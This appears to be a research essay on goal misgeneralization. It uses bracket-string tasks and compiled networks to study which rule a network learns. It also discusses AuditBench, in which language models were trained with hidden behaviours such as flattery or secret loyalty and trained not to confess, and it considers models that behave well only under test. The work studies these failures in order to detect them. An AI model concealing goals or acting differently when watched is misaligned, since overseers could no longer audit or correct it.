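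Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on understanding a model's reasoning when it acted. Newer models can do more of this reasoning without writing it down.

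Earlier training can also change how a model generalizes from the same fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

Such effects do not always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but that the effect mostly disappeared after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and stories survived later reinforcement learning.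 The two groups used different models, documents and tests, so either result may be specific to its setting.

There is also evidence that some alignment training generalizes well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in multi-turn behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers could already measure these problems, so the agents could keep improving their methods against several benchmarks at once. The result is weaker evidence about failures that have no benchmark.

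### Whether "goal" adds anything

A sceptic could object that the word "goal" adds nothing to these findings. "Unintended behaviour out of distribution" describes the agent that runs past the coin just as well, without attributing an aim to it. Any behaviour also maximizes some reward, such as one given for exactly those moves, so an observer can always find a goal after the fact. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally, and they apply it to an image classifier that recognized wolves by the snow in the background.

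A named proxy goal predicts competent action in situations nobody has tried yet. "Move right" predicts that the agent in the coin game will pass through the wall at the end of a level, while "move to the wall" predicts that it will stay there. A list of the agent's past failures predicts neither outcome. The definitions of goal misgeneralization also exclude goals made up to fit the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues fix the list of possible goals in advance and compare them with an explanation that involves no goal, while Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task on which the system performs almost as well as possible.

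The distinction also affects which remedy will work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how its actions affect the world and another of what is rewarding. Correcting errors in the model of the world makes the agent more competent, but if the model of reward is wrong, this can make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. The Sokoban agent needed a stronger plan. The agent in the coin game needed training levels with the coin somewhere else, because better running and jumping would only take it to the end of the level more reliably.

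The objection is more convincing when the system does not have to choose different actions to reach the same end. We learn no more about the image classifier by calling "detect snow" a goal than by calling it a shortcut. The maze networks trained on pictures with correct answers are similar, because "keep everything that is not in a dead end" predicts their mistakes whether or not it counts as a goal. Gopher's needless questions are an intermediate case, because "ask at least once" predicts what Gopher does in a dialogue but covers a very narrow range of behaviour.

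Nobody has named a proxy that predicts how Claude, after training on test-like dilemmas, will behave across the separate audits. The results show that its good behaviour generalized narrowly, but they are weaker evidence for a particular wrong goal than the agent experiments provide.

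## Algorithmic tasks as a testbed for learned objectives

Claude's audit results are hard to interpret after training on dilemmas like those in the test, because nobody can name the rule the model learned in place of the intended one. On a task with an exact rule, researchers can write down both the intended rule and a suspected proxy, then check which one a network's answers match. Most length tests compare answers only with the intended rule, so they measure accuracy but don't show what the wrong answers have in common.

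### Scoring a network against two rules

A length test can provide evidence about a learned objective under four conditions:

- The intended rule and a named proxy both give an answer for inputs of every length.
- The two rules agree on every training input.
- There are plenty of separating inputs.
- Researchers score the network against both rules, and also test it on equally long inputs where the rules agree.

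Inputs on which the intended rule and the proxy give the same answer show whether the network still works at the new length. Without them, researchers cannot tell a network that competently follows the proxy from one that has stopped working.

The two bracket rules from the opening example meet these conditions. Rule A, the intended rule, accepts every balanced string. Rule B, the proxy, accepts only balanced strings nested at most four deep. The rules agree on every string of up to eight symbols and often disagree on much longer balanced strings. Suppose researchers train a network on the short strings and test it on strings of length 40. The table gives the share of strings the network accepts in six invented cases.

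| Balanced, at most four deep | Balanced, deeper than four | Unbalanced | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | Intended rule |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | Intended rule with slips |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | Proxy |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | Proxy with slips |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Capability failure |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | Neither rule |

A network that rejects deep strings but handles long shallow ones is following the proxy. One that often errs on both has a capability failure, unless its errors fit some third rule. A network that rejects every long string could be following such a rule ("reject anything long"), or it could have stopped working. It would also match the proxy on every deep string, because the intended rule and the proxy give opposite answers there, so any answer that is wrong under one is right under the other. Only the shallow strings show that it is not following the proxy.

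Tasks with many possible answers give stronger evidence of which algorithm a network has learned. For example, a maze network produced the same incorrect images as the dead-end filling algorithm. In these tasks, the share of answers that match neither the intended algorithm nor the shortcut also directly measures how much the network's performance has broken down.

Longer strings are more often deeply nested, but they are also harder to process, so a test that only increases length can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of length. Comparing strings of the same length helps. For example, `((((()))))` and `(((())))()` both have five opening and five closing brackets, but rule B rejects only the first. If a network also rejects only the first, length cannot be the reason. A sharp change between depths four and five, at every length, would point to a cap on depth. A gradual decline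 as depth increases would suggest that the network counts less precisely at higher counts.

### Sorting the earlier failures

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) goes much further, arguing that for a rule without exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that the model learned a statistical pattern and not the rule. Errors show that the model does not compute the intended function on every input, but they do not prove that it learned a statistical pattern instead. Some of Mohsenvand's networks, for example, got most large sets wrong, but sharpening their attention without changing their weights made them almost perfect.

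Other failures look more like the result of a coherent rule. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trained 100 networks to judge whether two items were related, using data that covered relations of up to five steps. The networks then answered "no" for almost every related pair that was farther apart. This fits the rule "nothing more than five steps away is related", but a network can end up always answering "no" for other reasons, so the result only suggests that the networks learned a proxy.

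A less likely case of a learned proxy is the network in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, which could not repeat a word outside its training range of two to eight times. It failed even at one repetition, so limited memory cannot explain the failure. A possible proxy is "answers have two to eight words", and a network that followed it might write eight copies when the rule calls for nine. But performance already declined gradually as repetitions rose towards eight, which suggests fading reliability more than a fixed limit.

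The table sorts the better-understood failures from earlier sections.

| Failure | What the test changed | Pattern in the wrong answers | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-priority item, ordinary softmax network | Length | Priority plus a small bonus for class | Proxy |
| Brackets in the wrong order | Order | Equal numbers of each bracket | Proxy |
| Mazes with loops, network of Bansal and colleagues | Loops | Dead-end filling | Proxy |
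| Two cliques in a graph | Shape | Number of links per node | Proxy |
| Mazes with loops, PI-Net | Loops | Dead-end filling with pieces missing | Proxy partly preserved |
| Command sequences | Length | Correct actions that stop too soon | Wrong stopping rule, correct mapping |
| Tracking rearrangements | Length | Right parity, wrong order | Part of a valid method survives |
| Highest-priority item, soft count | Length | Errors vanish with sharper attention | Breakdown |
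| Large Sokoban levels | Size | Plan fades with distance | Breakdown |
| Sums of 100 digits | Length | Usually one wrong digit | Breakdown |
| Mazes whose start has several exits | Start position | None found | Breakdown |

Longer inputs exposed the proxy in only one of the four clear proxy cases. Researchers found the other three by changing something other than length. Most of the failures on longer or larger inputs are breakdowns or cases where a valid method only partly works.

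On present evidence, most published length failures therefore do not count as analogues of goal misgeneralization, because a drop in accuracy on longer inputs does not by itself show that the system remained competent. Many of them might still be analogues, since researchers who report only accuracy cannot distinguish a network that follows a proxy from one that can no longer count correctly. The eleven cases here are not a representative sample either, because they come from the few studies that looked for a cause.

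### What training behaviour can reveal about a goal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a general account of why behaviour in training may not identify a goal. They use "policy" to mean a rule that specifies what the system does in each situation. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. An alternative goal diverges substantially from the intended one if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the alternative does very badly at the intended goal.

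The bracket rules fit these definitions. Suppose a network earns a point under one goal for every verdict that agrees with rule A, and under the other for every verdict that agrees with rule B. On strings of up to eight symbols, a network gets a perfect score under one goal exactly when it does under the other, so the training environment is ambiguous. The goals also diverge substantially, because on the string `((((()))))` the best policy for rule B scores zero under rule A.

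Friedl and colleagues prove that training in such an environment may produce a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. They assume that the training method could produce any system that is optimal in training. Under that assumption, neither a perfect score nor more examples from the same distributions can rule out the wrong goal. They write about agents but note that their results also apply to other systems.

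One definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the system be optimal for some other goal in the new situation, but it does not limit what that goal can be. A network that classifies long strings erratically is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly those classifications. Researchers therefore cannot use the definition to distinguish a network that follows a proxy from one that has broken down unless they name the proxy in advance.

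Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that an agent can learn the unintended goal even when a small share of its training levels distinguish that goal from the intended one.

Friedl and colleagues apply their result to the problem of getting an AI system to report its beliefs honestly when people cannot check every answer. In one of their examples, engineers train a system to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the system could learn to predict what an engineer would say, which is wrong when the code has a bug too subtle for engineers to find.

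Rule B can play the same role in the bracket task. A person who labels strings by eye might reject anything nested more than four deep. They would still label every string of eight symbols or fewer correctly, so a network trained only on those strings can learn either whether a string is balanced or whether the labeller would accept it. If training includes deeper strings, the labels are wrong in a predictable way, and a network that fits them perfectly must learn the labeller's rule. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of both claims.

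How far the training data determine the learned rule also depends on the learner. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) proves that short inputs can determine the rule for a certain kind of learner, whose decisions do not depend on coordinates such as position. Networks that read positions can fit the same inputs but fail on longer ones. Of 30 runs in which a coordinate-independent learner fitted inputs of up to 40 symbols, 27 still worked at length 500, and their accuracy never fell below 96.9% at any length tested.

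A network may also contain more than one rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proposes that a model can approximate a mixture of policies, each for different conditions, and that training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies. Its demonstrations are deliberately simple and artificial. Still, the bracket networks that judged only unfamiliar strings by their first symbol behaved similarly, and their rule would not have been on a list of rules that fit the training data.

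### Changing which rule a network learns

The theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows what training may produce, but not how often. Researchers can measure the frequencies in small networks, because they can train hundreds of them and label every test string by both rules.

*Patterning* describes such an experiment on the bracket task where either nesting or counting explains the training data. It creates two new training sets by adding strings that both rules reject. Some are "almost nested", with an extra pair of closing brackets at the end of a balanced string. Others are "almost equal", with two more brackets of one kind than the other and a running count in which closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of the string. It then trains 100 networks on each of the three sets and tests them on strings with equal counts but improper nesting, which only the nesting rule rejects.

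| Training set | Average share of separating strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

All three training sets fit both rules, yet they produce very different networks. With "almost nested" strings in the data, all 100 networks learned to count. Training is therefore much more likely to produce some solutions than others that fit the data equally well, contrary to the theorem's assumption. Designers can also influence what a network learns through their choice of training set, without including any examples that separate the two rules. However, even with the best of the three sets, networks wrongly accepted about half of the separating strings.

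The researchers had chosen the strings by estimating how each one affects the local learning coefficient of the two solutions. This coefficient roughly measures how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to keep working, and the theory predicts that training favours solutions that need less precision. The "almost nested" strings raised the coefficient for nesting, as intended. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise it for counting, but mainly lowered it for nesting. The intervention worked for a different reason than the researchers expected, and they could discover this only because they could measure both solutions.

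### Checking what an interpretation predicts

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result applies to training methods that depend only on behaviour. Two networks that behave identically on the training data may still differ internally, and *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tests whether such differences reveal which rule each network learned.

The researchers used only strings like those in training to look for attention heads that track whether closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones at any point in a string. A network needs this information to apply the nesting rule but not to compare totals. Networks with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on strings where the two rules give different answers. One-layer networks, which never learned the nesting rule, had no such heads. The heads therefore helped identify which rule a network had learned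 when its behaviour in training could not.

To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, the researchers forced all attention to be uniform. As expected, this worsened performance on separating strings in networks whose heads always attended to the offending brackets. But performance improved in networks with a more common type of head, which attends to offending brackets only in some strings, so these heads interfered with the nesting rule even though they predicted it.

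Testing only on familiar strings would have missed this, because the same intervention lowered accuracy on them by just 0.6% on average. Its effects on familiar and separating strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). So if ablating a component does no harm on ordinary inputs, that is weak evidence that the component is unimportant on other inputs.

### Networks compiled from known programs

Separating strings show which rule a trained network follows but not the algorithm it uses. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) builds transformers from programs so that interpretability methods can be tested against a known algorithm. Its compiler takes a RASP program and works out which values each variable can take. It implements operations on single positions as feed-forward blocks and operations that gather information across positions as attention blocks. It then arranges the blocks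 in layers and writes out the weights, without any training.

One compiled network sorts a list of distinct numbers. Its first attention layer counts how many others are smaller than each number, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. The second layer moves each number to its place. In contrast, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a trained sorting network repeatedly finds the next larger number. If an interpretability method attributed this procedure to the compiled network, the error could be detected by comparing the result with Lindner and colleagues' program.

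Their examples also include a bracket checker. Researchers could compile one network for each bracket rule and test whether a method can distinguish the networks using only short strings, on which their outputs are identical.

Compiled networks are less useful for studying length generalization itself. The compiler needs a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length so that it can list every value each variable can take. The compiled network therefore has a length limit, even if the RASP program works at any length.

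Compiled networks are also easier to read than many trained networks because each variable gets its own dimensions in the network's internal state, whereas trained networks often store several features in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress compiled networks into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in overlapping directions, which makes them a somewhat more realistic test.

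Writing many RASP programs by hand is slow. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with their compiled weights. Language models wrote some of these programs, and people checked them. GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, correctly wrote 57 of 101 test programs.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones. Several groups have recovered RASP programs from networks compiled with Tracr, where they can compare the result with the original program. Huang and colleagues extracted programs from normally trained transformers, which is closer to the real problem, but they had no original program and could only check whether the outputs matched. A method is more credible if it both recovers known programs from compiled networks and matches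 the outputs of trained ones than if it does only one of these.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can also train a language model to behave in a particular way and then ask auditors to identify that behaviour, so the auditors' findings can be checked against a known answer. Marks and colleagues audited a model with a hidden objective in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country.

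They created four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. They also trained all the models, by one of two methods, not to confess when asked. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that at least one of the guesses was right.

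| Tools available to the agent | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many plain-text prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus an intervention meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

With the plain-text prompts, the model continues a text outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it would hide as an assistant. Letting the agent write such prompts itself gave no improvement over chat. Tools that examine a model's activations helped on some models, but less than the best prompting tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, because the agent might use the tool too little, fail to separate evidence from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion.

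Audit success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. It helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and its benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. A method's success on one artificial set of models can therefore be a poor guide to its success on another, which is also a problem with compiled transformers.

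These audits are closer than bracket tasks to the problem that worries alignment researchers, since they involve large models that conceal something. But Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model directly, so the audits cannot show how an unintended goal arises from data that also fit the intended one. In the bracket tasks, nobody chose which rule each network would learn, and researchers can check which one it learned string by string, without relying on a language model to judge whether a description is close enough.

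### Objections to the analogy

Training a bracket classifier is analogous to training an agent with a goal in that both select one of several solutions that fit the same data, whether the solution is a classification rule or a goal. An agent can then find new ways to reach its goal, resist obstacles and use improved abilities to pursue it. Tests on brackets cannot show any of this, because a bracket classifier has no plans or goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a related distinction when they describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning but concerned with shortcut reward functions, not shortcut policies. To study how a learned goal affects behavior, researchers need agents in environments with exact rules, such as the keys-and-chests game or Sokoban.

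Another limitation of these tasks is that their rules cover every input, whereas human intentions do not. Rule A determines the correct label for a string of a million brackets, but people often have no settled view of what an AI system should do in a situation they have never considered. In such cases, no separating input has a correct label. Knutson and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem when they had to decide which changes to a maze were a reasonable test. Researchers can imitate part of it by hiding some of the exact rule from whoever labels the training data, as with the labeller who cannot follow deep nesting. Because the researchers still know the true answer, they can measure how the network handles the cases that the hidden part of the rule covers. This imitates a supervisor's ignorance of the right answer, but not cases where there is no right answer yet.

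Small networks trained on bracket strings also do not detect that they are being tested. This makes their scores easier to interpret, but success in identifying their rules is little evidence that the same methods would work on a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Researchers could add a marker to some strings, train a network to follow rule A when the marker is present and rule B when it is absent, and then test whether their methods find rule B using only marked strings. Such a network would have a conditional rule but would not have been trained to conceal it. The models in AuditBench are closer to a model that hides its behavior, because they were trained not to confess.

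Finally, methods that work on small models may fail on large ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* acknowledges that single attention heads matter less in larger models and interpretable structure is harder to find when nobody knows the candidate rules. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though parts of it might be. Small networks are therefore more useful for finding faults in a method than for showing that it is reliable. If a method cannot distinguish nesting from counting in a two-layer transformer, its users should explain why it would do better on a model a million times larger. They may have a good explanation, since some methods depend on the model describing itself in words, which a bracket classifier cannot do.
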